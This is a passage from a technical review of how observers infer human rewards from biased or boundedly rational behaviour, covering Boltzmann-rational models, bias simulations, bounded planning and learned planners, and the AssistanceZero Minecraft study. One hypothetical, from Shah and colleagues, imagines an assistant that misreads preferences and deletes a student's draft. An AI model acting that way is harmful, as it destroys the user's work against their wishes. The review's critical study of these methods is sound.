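In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) give a clearer case of behaviour that random error cannot explain. They asked 30 people to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a late fee. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating had the lower expected cost, but most people still chose to stop. If the stated costs are the true rewards, no value of β can reproduce this, because the Boltzmann-rational model never makes the worse of two options the more likely choice. Prospect theory can, because it allows for people overweighting small probabilities and losses. A robot arm that used this model also worked more efficiently with people in a cup-stacking task. As in Lunar Lander, the gains were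 in prediction and collaboration, and the researchers did not test whether the model recovers unknown rewards.

### Biases as changes to one equation

To measure recovery across many biases, Chan and colleagues turned to simulation. They started from the Bellman equation, which a rational planner can use to calculate the value V of each state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

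The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes. Each bias changes one part of this equation.

| Part changed | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Random error | A weighted average replaces the maximum, as in the Boltzmann-rational model |
| Probabilities P | Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
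| Probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism | Good or bad outcomes seem more likely than they are |
| Reward r | Prospect bias | Large rewards feel less than proportionally large, and losses can weigh more than gains |
| Sum of present and future | Focus on peaks | The most intense moment matters more than the total |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | A lower γ, a fixed number of steps, or hyperbolic discounting |

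The experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states could carry a reward, with four possible values each, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The observer knew the exact bias and its strength, watched up to 30 steps of behaviour, and used Bayes' rule to infer the reward function. The score was the log loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the true reward function). Lower scores are better, and an observer that considers all 64 candidates equally likely scores 4.16.

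Chan and colleagues found that every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the observer learned more from a biased person than from a rational one, although they had expected rational behaviour to be the most informative. They found similar results in a five-by-five grid with slippery ice. In one example, a rational walker always detoured around a hole to reach a large reward, whether a smaller reward nearby was worth 0 or 1. A walker who planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward if it was worth 1, and so revealed its value.

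The third test was the driving task described earlier, in which a driver merges between two cars. The four candidate rewards differed only in how much the driver cared about keeping to a target speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four. Drivers who planned three steps ahead merged normally if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The observer's log loss was 1.383 for the seven-step driver and 0.690 for the three-step driver. Treating all four rewards as equally likely gives a loss of 1.386, so the observer learned almost nothing from the seven-step driver. A loss of 0.690 is about what an observer would get after narrowing the four rewards to two equally likely ones.

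Real people may not have these biases at the most informative strengths. In the random problems, Chan and colleagues compared each bias at its best setting, and extreme settings often made inference worse. The illusion of control was among the three best biases with its parameter at 0.1. Someone with that setting thinks all possible outcomes are almost equally likely, which is closer to the opposite of an illusion of control.

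### Why mistakes can be informative

Chan and colleagues explain the result with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let θ be the reward, d(θ) the policy that a planner produces from it, and H the entropy, or uncertainty. Then

I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ | d(θ))

This is the most an observer can learn about the reward on average, even from perfect knowledge of the person's policy. If a planner responds to many rewards with the same policy, the observer can't tell those rewards apart. Rational planners often do this, because a change in the reward affects their behaviour only if it changes which action is best.

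The paper proves that the difference can be as large as possible. Suppose one option is worth 0 and another is worth a whole number from 1 to N. A rational person always takes the second option, whatever it is worth, so their policy carries no information about its value. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. Each value produces a different frequency, so the policy identifies the value exactly.

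The proof assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, but real observers see a limited number of choices. If the option is worth 9, the person passes it up about once in 8,100 choices, and if it is worth 10, about once in 22,000. Telling these two values apart would take tens of thousands of observations. The observer also has to know β. The proof's example of an informative mistake is random error, which the standard model already includes, so the proof shows that mistakes can carry information but gives no special reason to prefer named biases. The results when the observer left those biases out are a better reason to model them.

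### Treating a biased person as merely noisy

Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer who assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, whatever their true bias. Performance fell by much more than it had varied across correctly modelled biases. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior.

An observer can do worse than the prior by becoming confident in the wrong reward. With four equally likely candidates, the prior gives the true reward 25% and scores 1.39. An observer misled by the evidence into giving it 5% scores 3.0. In the slippery grid, a walker who sees only four steps ahead heads for a small reward because the large one is out of sight. An observer who assumes the walker has seen both concludes that the small reward can't be worth much less than the large one.

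The comparison probably overstates the error from using the simple model, because β stayed at 10, and Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β helps with some biases. The error also depends on how much the bias changes behaviour. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports simulations in which small differences between the assumed and actual policies led to small errors in the inferred reward.

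Chan and colleagues' most useful result for practice is that an observer can benefit from modelling a bias without knowing its exact strength. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still gave much better inferences than the Boltzmann-rational model. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low γ and planning a fixed number of steps ahead, was also better than assuming random error. Approximate knowledge was often enough to avoid the worst mistakes, but learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still required a precise model.

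### Assuming the wrong bias

The two kinds of short-sightedness are similar, so confusing them is a mild mistake. A harder test would have the observer assume a bias that the person doesn't have at all. This could easily happen in practice. Psychologists often fit people's repeated choices with a learning model that has separate learning rates for different kinds of news, and the fits usually suggest that people learn more from good news and from news that confirms their choices. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted the same model to a simulated learner that used Bayes' rule and had neither bias, and the fit still showed both. An observer who trusted that fit would correct for biases the learner didn't have.

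In the earlier example of the snack and the meal, an assistant that wrongly assumes steep discounting brings a meal worth 0.61 to someone who would rather have a snack worth 2, which loses 1.39. An assistant that wrongly assumes no discounting brings the snack to someone for whom the meal is worth 4.9, which loses 2.9. With these numbers, an unsure assistant should bring the meal once it gives steep discounting a probability above about 32%. Considering several models, as Evans and colleagues do, is safer than committing to one, but it only helps if at least one of them is close to the truth. That is one reason to learn the planner from data, as Shah and colleagues tried to do.

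Some details of a bias may also be impossible to check. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) assumes that people are fully sophisticated because their degree of naivety depends on what they expect to do later, which choice data don't show. Even a correct model of the bias may not be enough to infer preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that, in general, unlimited data from a hyperbolic discounter leave the reward too ambiguous to determine the best policy under a different form of discounting. This is a problem for an assistant meant to help someone resist temptation, since it has to plan without the discounting that produced the person's behaviour. Evans and colleagues' examples have only a few restaurants, each with a couple of unknown utilities, which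 leaves much less room for ambiguity.

### Recent tests

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure which hazards drivers tend to overlook. The study simulated 1,000 drivers with different attentional biases and a known reward, then estimated each driver's biases from 125 drives. A tendency to ignore traffic cones was easier to recover than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times as large, so drivers usually attended to parked cars whatever their bias, and their behaviour revealed little about it. The biases with the most serious consequences may therefore be the hardest to measure.

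With real people, researchers can at least check a fitted bias against independent measurements. Kim and colleagues, whose model lets a person's foresight vary with the situation, compared its estimates with questionnaires. In the pedestrian task, more anxious people varied their foresight less (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after controlling for game score. With the same control, more impulsive people changed their foresight more when close to another car in the driving task (0.42). The correlation in the pedestrian task was −0.25 and not significant. Kim and colleagues interpreted both impulsivity results as stronger forms of the average response, which was to look further ahead when driving and less far ahead when crossing. However, the driving measure was only weakly consistent across training runs on the same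 data (reliability of 0.17 to 0.28). The estimates may capture something real about the participants, but they are too unstable to justify correcting any one person's inferred preferences.

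## The case for modelling limited thinking

A list of biases has no natural end, and each bias needs its own equation and parameter. But many biases may come from limits on people's time, memory and attention. Someone who plans only a few steps ahead will look short-sighted. Someone who forgets what they saw will act on false beliefs, and someone who can't tell what an option is worth will rely on whatever is easy to compare. According to computational rationality, a theory in cognitive science, people choose about as well as these limits allow. If so, an observer who models the limits could predict many of the biases without listing them.

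Models of limited thinking also account for how difficult a problem is, which the Boltzmann-rational model leaves out. A person whose search is limited should make more mistakes when the best option is hard to find, and fewer when they have longer to think.

### A price on thinking

The simplest model of this kind puts a price on departing from habit. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, use it to describe people who review an AI assistant's suggestions. Let q(a) be the probability that the person would take action a without thinking, and U(a) the action's value. The person picks the probabilities p(a) that maximise

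Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/κ) Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)]

The second sum measures how far the person moves away from the default, and a higher κ makes moving cheaper. The solution is

p(a) ∝ q(a) exp(κU(a))

If the default is to choose uniformly at random, this model becomes the Boltzmann-rational model, with κ equal to β. The standard model therefore already describes a limited thinker with no habits.

Habits can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a new phone contract is worth 1 more than the old one, κ is 1, and the person's default is to keep the old contract 90% of the time. The odds of switching are (0.1/0.9) × e, or about 0.30, so the person switches 23% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 and no default would conclude that the old contract is worth 1.2 more than the new one.

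### Planning a little, then acting

This formula penalises thinking without describing how people think. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) simulates the planning itself. One of its tasks is a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key can be used only once.

The modelled player wants one particular gem. Before moving, it draws a random search budget, the number of situations it will consider, which averages 38 with the paper's main settings. The player mostly explores situations with a low estimated total cost, f, which is the cost so far plus a rough guess of the distance left. The probability of exploring a situation next is proportional to exp(−f/γ), so a higher γ makes the search more random. When the budget runs out, the player carries out its partial plan and then plans again. Because the rough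 guess ignores locked doors, the player may use a key to get closer to the gem and then find a second locked door in the way.

The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each move, the observer gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted that move, and extends a plan only when the player has reached the end of it. The Boltzmann baseline has to calculate the value of each situation under every possible goal before it can interpret the first move.

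The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of the moves, and the average computing time per move. The "preview" version of the baseline received all the players' paths in advance and concentrated its calculations on them.

| Task (possible goals) | Bounded planning | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 53% → 67%, 2.6 s | 33% → 92%, 0.2 s | 42% → 86%, 0.1 s |
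| Gem maze (3) | 74% → 74%, 0.9 s | 33% → 33%, 154 s | 44% → 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling with blocks (5) | 78% → 91%, 4.2 s | 42% → 56%, 64 s | 73% → 96%, 2.1 s |
| Cyberattacks (20) | 65% → 87%, 28 s | 5% → 5%, 1,069 s | 94% → 100%, 6.0 s |

The ordinary baseline did no better than chance in the gem maze and the cyberattack task because it had too little computing power for its calculations to converge. Its failure there doesn't show that the Boltzmann model describes the players badly. With the preview, the baseline ended up more accurate than bounded planning in all four tasks, even though the bounded-planning model had generated the imperfect players. The preview is impossible in live use, so bounded planning has a practical advantage in large problems. Bounded planning was also more accurate early on in three of the four tasks, when an assistant could still help.

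Bounded planning also usually gave the true goal a higher probability. After three quarters of the moves in the spelling task, that probability was typically about 90%, against 45% for the baseline with preview. The baseline's settings probably explain part of this gap. With β = 1, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, a step towards the goal is at most about 1.2 times as likely as a step away from it, so each move is weak evidence. With a higher β, the baseline would have put more probability on whichever goal it ranked most likely.

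The tests with people were small. Eight people watched ten paths through the gem maze and guessed the goals. Their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with the bounded-planning observer's guesses and at 0.51 with the guesses of the baseline with preview. Five other people played the games. After three quarters of their moves, the bounded-planning observer ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in the spelling task. This second test checked whether the method works when the real planner is unknown, and it did not include the baseline.

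Alanqary, Lin and colleagues ran a larger test in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) and fitted each model's settings to people's guesses. In one maze, a player who wants the red gem spends a key on the first of two doors without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second. People watching identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened. The Boltzmann observer shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the player could get without a key, because its assumption that the player plans perfectly makes it hard to explain why they would put the gem they want out of reach.

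Across 16 such paths, the guesses of 18 people correlated at 0.87 with the full model's. However, limited planning accounted for only some of the errors on the list. Alanqary and colleagues also added slips, in which the player makes an unintended move, and for the spelling task they added confused goals, such as building "paer" for "pear". Without slips, the model matched people much less well on paths where the player took a few false steps. On those paths, the Boltzmann model did slightly better than the full one.

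All these tests gave the observer a short list of possible goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), a player stacks lettered blocks to spell an English word, and the goal could be any of 145 to 807 words, depending on the blocks available. The model observer generates words that would complete the letters already stacked, then drops those that would make the player's moves wasteful. Its guesses overlapped with those of 100 people slightly more than guesses from exact inference over every word did (0.33 to 0.36 against 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match). Its accuracy was similar, and it used much less computation.

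A goal is also a very simple kind of reward. An observer who knows that someone wants the blue gem still doesn't know how much that person would give up to get it.

### How long someone searched

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas infer numerical rewards together with the amount of thinking behind each choice. The observer assumes that people run a certain search procedure but doesn't know when they stop. If b is the stopping point, the probability of an action is

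P(a|s) = Σ P(b) P(a|s, R, b)

where the sum runs over every possible b. Repeating the search for each stopping point would be slow. But many procedures improve their answer step by step and can stop at any time, so one long run also produces the answers of all the shorter ones.

In the first test, simulated walkers moved through mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. They looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and judged the squares they could see by a rough formula. Jacob and colleagues compared their model with a Boltzmann model on this task, and then with close rivals on two sets of human data:

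| Task | How the researchers grouped the data | Rival model | Inferred search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move in simulated mazes | By walker | 20% | 44% |
| Colour a speaker means | By players' skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour a speaker means | By difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Next move in chess | By player's rating | 43.8% | 44.2% |
| Next move in chess | By opponent's rating | 43.8% | 44.2% |
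| Next move in chess | By time allowed | 43.6% | 44.2% |

The large gain in the mazes is unsurprising, because the walkers followed the model that performed best. The observer inferred almost perfectly how far ahead each walker looked, yet predicted fewer than half of the moves. Jacob and colleagues concluded that the remaining errors came from the inferred rewards, so the observer had not recovered the rewards well even with the correct model of how the walkers planned.

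In the colour task, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a more obvious purple. The data covered 46,994 rounds between real people. Search time here means how many steps of reasoning about the listener the speaker takes. When the researchers grouped games by difficulty, the search-time model did worse than both the Boltzmann model and a listener that took every description literally (83.3%).

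The chess comparison used two versions of the same tree search, a method that explores promising sequences of moves. The first, the model of limited thinking, varied how many positions the player examined, and the second varied how much the player relied on first instincts. The first did better by about half a percentage point or less. Jacob and colleagues had also learned the value of chess positions beforehand and held it fixed, so the comparison did not test whether modelling limited thinking helps infer what someone wants.

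The estimated search times are stronger evidence for the model than its accuracy is. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, although the model does not assume that stronger players think further ahead. In the colour game, the weakest players' descriptions fitted a model of purely literal speakers. A real limit on computation would produce both results.

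### Options that are hard to value

Limited thinking can also distort a single choice between a few options. Suppose 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. When the London trip without coffee is added as a third option, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%. Psychologists call such changes context effects. The Bradley–Terry model, extended to three options, can't produce this rise, because in it a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other context effects: extreme options can make a middle one more attractive, and similar options can draw choices away from each other.

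These effects may look like evidence that people have no stable preferences. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, build on a theory by the cognitive scientist Andrew Howes and his colleagues in which preferences are stable but hard to read. The chooser has two sources of information:

- a noisy estimate of each option's value, equal to the true value plus a normally distributed error
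- a noisy comparison of each pair of options on each attribute, such as price, which comes out as lower, higher or about the same

The chooser combines the two by Bayes' rule and takes the option with the highest expected value. A poor third option matters because beating it raises another option's expected value. Suppose the values of trips follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With no other information, the chooser expects a trip to be worth 0, but a trip that is better than another one is worth 0.56 on average. If the direct estimates of Paris and London are very noisy, knowing that London with coffee beats London without it can therefore lead the chooser to pick London with coffee over Paris.

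An outside observer sees the options and the choice, but not the noisy estimates and comparisons the chooser relied on. To calculate the probability of a choice, the observer has to average over everything the chooser might have perceived and work out what the chooser would have concluded in each case. This is too slow to repeat thousands of times, so De Peuter and colleagues train two neural networks to approximate the calculation. The first learns from simulated options to turn noisy estimates and comparisons into expected values. The second learns to predict the resulting choice from the options, the chooser's preferences and the amount of noise. The observer then adjusts the preferences and noise until the second network's predictions fit real choices. In a test with gambles, the first network ranked three options in the same order as the original calculation 92% of the time.

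The main rival was the linear context logit (LCL), which Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, designed to learn context effects without a theory of where they come from. In the LCL, the weight a person puts on each attribute depends on the average attributes of the options:

weights = θ + A × (average attributes)

In Tomlinson and Benson's example, a diner choosing among cheap restaurants gives service speed a weight of 2 and wine a weight of 0. Among expensive restaurants, the weights swap. The matrix A has one number for each pair of attributes, so it can capture many patterns, but learning them requires data.

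### Better predictions and worse rankings

De Peuter and colleagues compared the models on four sets of human choices. In the most useful set for judging preference recovery, people chose the more compact of two US voting districts. Small groups of people had also ranked six sets of districts by compactness, so the researchers could check whether the utilities inferred from the choices put the districts in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of districts in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

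The first fits went badly for every richer model. The researchers then added regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's extra parameters close to values chosen in advance. The table shows prediction errors from the fits without regularisation, where lower is better.

| Model | Prediction error on unseen choices | τ without regularisation | τ with regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | 0.162 | not applied |
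| LCL | 3,305 | −0.36 | 0.286 |
| Noisy comparisons | 3,371 | −0.17 | 0.622 |
| Noisy comparisons plus LCL | 3,276 | −0.04 | 0.525 |

Without regularisation, all three richer models predicted choices better than Bradley–Terry but ranked the districts worse. Their ranking scores were negative, meaning they put more pairs of districts in the wrong order than in the right order. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that people disagreed about what makes a district compact. A model with one set of utilities for everyone can improve its predictions by treating these disagreements as context effects, which distorts the utilities.

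With regularisation, the noisy-comparison model put about 81% of pairs in the right order, against 64% for the LCL and 58% for Bradley–Terry. The LCL had a lower prediction error than the noisy-comparison model, 3,305 against 3,371, but those figures come from different fits from the ones that produced the final rankings. The models also differed very little in prediction. The typical probability they gave to the actual choice was 52.8% for Bradley–Terry, 53.4% for noisy comparisons and 54.1% for the LCL. These are all so close to chance that prediction error is weak evidence of which model has the better utilities.

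The recovery result is promising, but weaker than the scores of 0.622 against 0.162 suggest. De Peuter and colleagues tuned the regularisation on one of the six rankings and then included that ranking in the final score. They report p < 0.001, but the Wilcoxon test they used can't give a p-value below about 0.016 with six pairs of scores. They presumably counted their 25 repeated fits as separate evidence.

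The regularisation is also hard to interpret. Under it, people almost never misjudge which district scores higher on an attribute, but their direct estimates of value have a noise level of about 25. According to the paper's appendix, the network's training examples for this task rarely had noise above 4. If the researchers used the same network, they applied it far outside its training range, which would make it unclear how much of the gain came from the cognitive theory.

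The result is further limited because people chose between only two options, so the effects of adding a third, which motivated the theory, could not occur. They were also judging a shape, which may not involve the same errors as deciding what they want.

The other three datasets allowed only tests of prediction. Noisy comparisons beat the LCL on hotels (536 against 553) and slightly on rental properties (100,450 against 100,683). They lost on cars (7,322 against 7,290), though not by a statistically significant margin. De Peuter and colleagues attribute the loss to having too few sets of cars to train the networks. The theory helped most when data were scarce. In a replay of 75 people's property choices, the researchers used each model to choose the 25 most informative questions for each person. After every question, the noisy-comparison model predicted the remaining answers significantly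 better than the LCL and Bradley–Terry, because it didn't have to learn the context effects from scratch.

De Peuter and colleagues also simulated designers of car frames and drainage networks, and inferred their preferences well enough to make good recommendations after about ten questions. However, the simulated designers made their choices using the same network that the observer used to interpret those choices. The researchers also did not test whether Bradley–Terry would have done worse.

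### Memory, attention and the effort of checking

Researchers have since applied the same approach to other limits. Some models in Rawat and Rust's survey assume that learning about a situation takes effort, and that people stop when more information isn't worth it. The observer infers both the reward and the effort of getting information, which can be difficult because different combinations may produce the same behaviour. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) examines a similar problem in movement tasks. For example, someone whose throws fall short may expect the target to be close or may dislike the effort of throwing far. The paper uses a neural network in place of a slow calculation.

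Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model forgetting in *More Than Irrational*. A simulated person looks at an object in a side room, then has to walk to whichever end of a corridor has the matching object. At each step, the person loses each memory of the object with probability θ. The researchers trained the person to act as well as possible with this memory, and changing θ alone produced several kinds of odd behaviour. At θ = 0.4 the person lingers to take several looks, at 0.7 they go back to check, and at 1 they guess without looking. An observer who ignored forgetting might conclude that the person who lingers likes the side room.

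After watching 100 steps, the observer's average error in θ was below 0.01, although in one run 0.4 and 0.6 both remained plausible for a while because they led to similar actions. The simulated assistant then learned to remind moderately forgetful people what they had seen, and to tell very forgetful people where to go. But the observer was given both the person's goal, which was to reach the matching object, and the form of the memory model. The experiment therefore did not test whether the observer could infer a preference and a memory limit together.

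The 2026 paper by the same researchers does infer both. It concerns people who accept or reject an assistant's suggested changes to a design, and it assumes that larger changes take more effort to check. If a change raises the design's value by ΔV and lies at distance d from the current version, the probability that the person accepts it is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[ΔV − ρg(d)]))

Here g(d) grows with distance and ρ measures how burdensome the person finds checking. Suppose κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and g(d) = d². A change at distance 3 that would improve the design by 3 has a net appeal of 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, so the person accepts it 18% of the time. An observer using Bradley–Terry with β = 1 would conclude that the change makes the design worse by 1.5.

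To correct for this, the assistant has to learn ρ. It learns little from suggesting very small changes, which are the easiest to accept, because the effort of checking hardly affects the answer. It also learns little from suggesting very large ones, because the person will almost certainly refuse. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative suggestion is one the person will probably reject. In this example, that suggestion is at a distance of about 3, where an answer gives roughly three times as much information about ρ as it does at distance 2, where the person is equally likely to accept or reject.

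In simulations where checking took a lot of effort, the full method reached the person's preferred design in 51.5% of runs, while a simpler assistant that always suggested the most valuable design never did. Allowing for the average person's checking effort raised success to 20%, and inferring each person's own effort raised it only to 21.5%. The rest of the gain came from planning ahead, which meant choosing suggestions partly for what the assistant could learn from the answers. When checking took less effort, planning ahead gave no advantage over the simpler methods. The simulated people followed the assumed response model exactly, and the study did not include real users.

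## The case for learning the human model from data

Modeling named biases or limits on thinking requires someone to work out in advance how people go wrong. Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this well enough. They imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer who knew only about hyperbolic discounting would look for a short-term pleasure to explain this, and might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant that believed this could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. If people's errors are this varied, it may be better to learn from data how they turn wants into actions.

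### What the observer still has to assume

Data can't fully replace assumptions, because if a person might plan in any way at all, any reward can explain any behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Even then, someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative. To tell them apart, the observer must either know the person's reward in some of the tasks or assume that the person is close to optimal.

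The model of the planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure follows a standard planning calculation. Value iteration applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, so the value of a good square spreads to the squares around it. The network does ten rounds of this, but it learns from behaviour how the value spreads. Every step is differentiable, so the observer can calculate how a small change to the planner or the reward would change the predicted actions. Gradient descent can then fit the planner to the person's actions when the rewards are known, or fit the rewards when the planner is known.

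The known-rewards method trains the planner on 7,000 mazes where the observer knows the rewards, then infers the rewards in 1,000 others. The near-optimal method works without known rewards. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then uses that planner to roughly estimate the person's rewards, and finally adjusts the planner and the estimates together.

### Twelve simulated people

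Shah and colleagues tested both methods in random 14-by-14 mazes with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. The simulated people were an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and an overconfident and an underconfident planner, who misjudged how often their moves would succeed. Each had a version that always took the action it judged best and one that chose with Boltzmann noise. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational planner, then kept it fixed.

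The table shows how much of the attainable reward an agent earned when it planned with the inferred rewards, averaged over six people without noise, six with noise, and all twelve.

| How the observer modelled the planner | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
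| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact calculation, assumed near-rational | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average. But five of the six people without noise had a systematic bias, and for them learning was no better overall than assuming they had no bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that these people usually reached the best square in the end, and that knowing its location was almost enough to do well.

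Most of the benefit of learning came from detecting noise. An observer who knew only whether each person was noisy, and assumed a Boltzmann-rational planner if so and an optimal one if not, would have averaged 85.7%. The near-optimal method barely beat that. The known-rewards method gained about four points more, nearly all of it from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, where it earned almost 99% and the Boltzmann assumption earned about 76%. On the other four noisy people, both earned about 89%. The evidence that a learned planner can correct for a systematic bias, beyond measuring noise, therefore comes mostly from two simulated people. Learning the planner also took thousands of mazes with known rewards, and the observer saw what the person would do in every square of each maze.

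Without the near-optimal start, joint learning earned only 2.6%, whichever of the twelve people the network had watched. Yet, as with the optimal planner, this version best predicted how the five biased people without noise would move, and the exact calculation predicted it worst. Choosing between the methods by how well they predicted behaviour would therefore have meant picking the one whose inferred rewards were useless.

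### Whether approximation cancels the gain

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning is "dwarfed" by the loss in accuracy from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. Their main evidence is the optimal planner, for whom the exact calculation earned 98.1% and the learning methods about 87%. The exact calculation also beat both learning methods for all five biased people without noise. It did worse than the learning methods for noisy people, earning only 8.7% for the Boltzmann-rational person. Its average over all twelve people was 71.9%, well below either learning method.

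Comparing the exact calculation with the network that assumed an optimal planner separates the effect of precision from the effect of the human model. Precision added about nine points for people without noise but less than one point for people with noise, because it can't correct a badly wrong assumption. The published results don't include an exact calculation that expects the right amount of noise, which is the obvious alternative to learning. It might have performed best, since noise was most of what the learning methods detected. The paper's results support its more cautious recommendation, to combine flexible learning with what psychologists already know about biases, better than they support its claim about approximation.

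### Learning one person's habits

The Boltzmann policy distribution, Laidlaw and Dragan's model of people who pick one way of behaving and stick to it, is a compromise of this kind. To represent the enormous range of possible behaviour in Overcooked, they trained a network that takes the state of the game and a list of 1,000 random numbers. Each list produces a different style of play, and the training favours styles that score well and differ from one another. They then simulated 50,000 such players and trained a second network to predict a player's next action from the actions so far. None of this requires human data. Given a real person's actions, the second network adapts its predictions to that person's habits within a game of about three minutes.

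The standard model predicted real players no better than chance, and the new model did better partly because players often stand still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the moments when people did nothing, the standard model improved but still predicted less well than the new one. The collaboration tests used an imitation of human players as the partner instead of real people.

These tests supplied the reward, but Laidlaw and Dragan argue that their better predictor should also be better at learning rewards, because a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known will not infer the right reward when it is unknown. They left this to future work. The argument is plausible, and stronger than it would be for joint learning in the mazes, because a model that is given the reward can't improve its predictions by distorting it. But when the reward is unknown, a model that readily attributes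 repeated choices to habit will learn little about the reward from them, even when the person repeats a choice because they like it.

### Assistants that practise with simulated people

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compares human models on a much larger problem. A person builds a house in Minecraft, and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. This is an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant share a reward that only the person knows at the start. Here, every block that brings the building closer to the plan earns a point, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans.

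The assistant learns by practising with a simulated person, so its training depends on the human model. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions. They had assigned the plans, so they knew the rewards behind the behaviour, as the known-rewards method in the mazes required. They then compared eight human models. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to pursue the reward, and one of these approximated the Boltzmann-rational model. Three imitated the recordings. The other three used piKL, which searches for moves that advance the plan but favours those that are likely under the imitation model. piKL resembles the formula that penalises departures from habit, with the habit learned from data.

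The table shows the reward-based models and the best predictor from each of the other groups. Prediction error is the average log loss on the actions of real people building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | Plan finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking planner | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
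| Imitation plus planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The approximately Boltzmann-rational model did worse than spreading probability evenly over the game's roughly 20,000 actions, which would give an error of about 9.9. Pure imitation predicted people best but built much more slowly than they did, because its small errors accumulated. Imitation plus planning predicted slightly less well but behaved much more like a person over a whole session.

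Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with imitation plus planning did best, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. However, six of the eight simulated partners in these tests were built from the same recordings, which favoured assistants trained with models built from recordings.

The study with real people had 16 participants and tested only one assistant trained on a human model, the one that combined imitation with planning. That assistant significantly reduced the number of blocks participants had to place or break. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the human model contributed, because the study didn't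 test an assistant trained on a simpler one.

The experiment comes closer to preference recovery than most, because the assistant must infer an unknown plan from the person's actions. It estimates the probability of each type of block at each location. But the comparison of human models measured forms of return, namely how much of the plan was finished and how much work the person saved, rather than how accurately the assistant inferred the plan. Some help, such as digging a foundation, needs little knowledge of the plan. The assistant had also trained on many other houses, so it could guess a good deal about a new one without understanding the builder.

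### One model for many experiments

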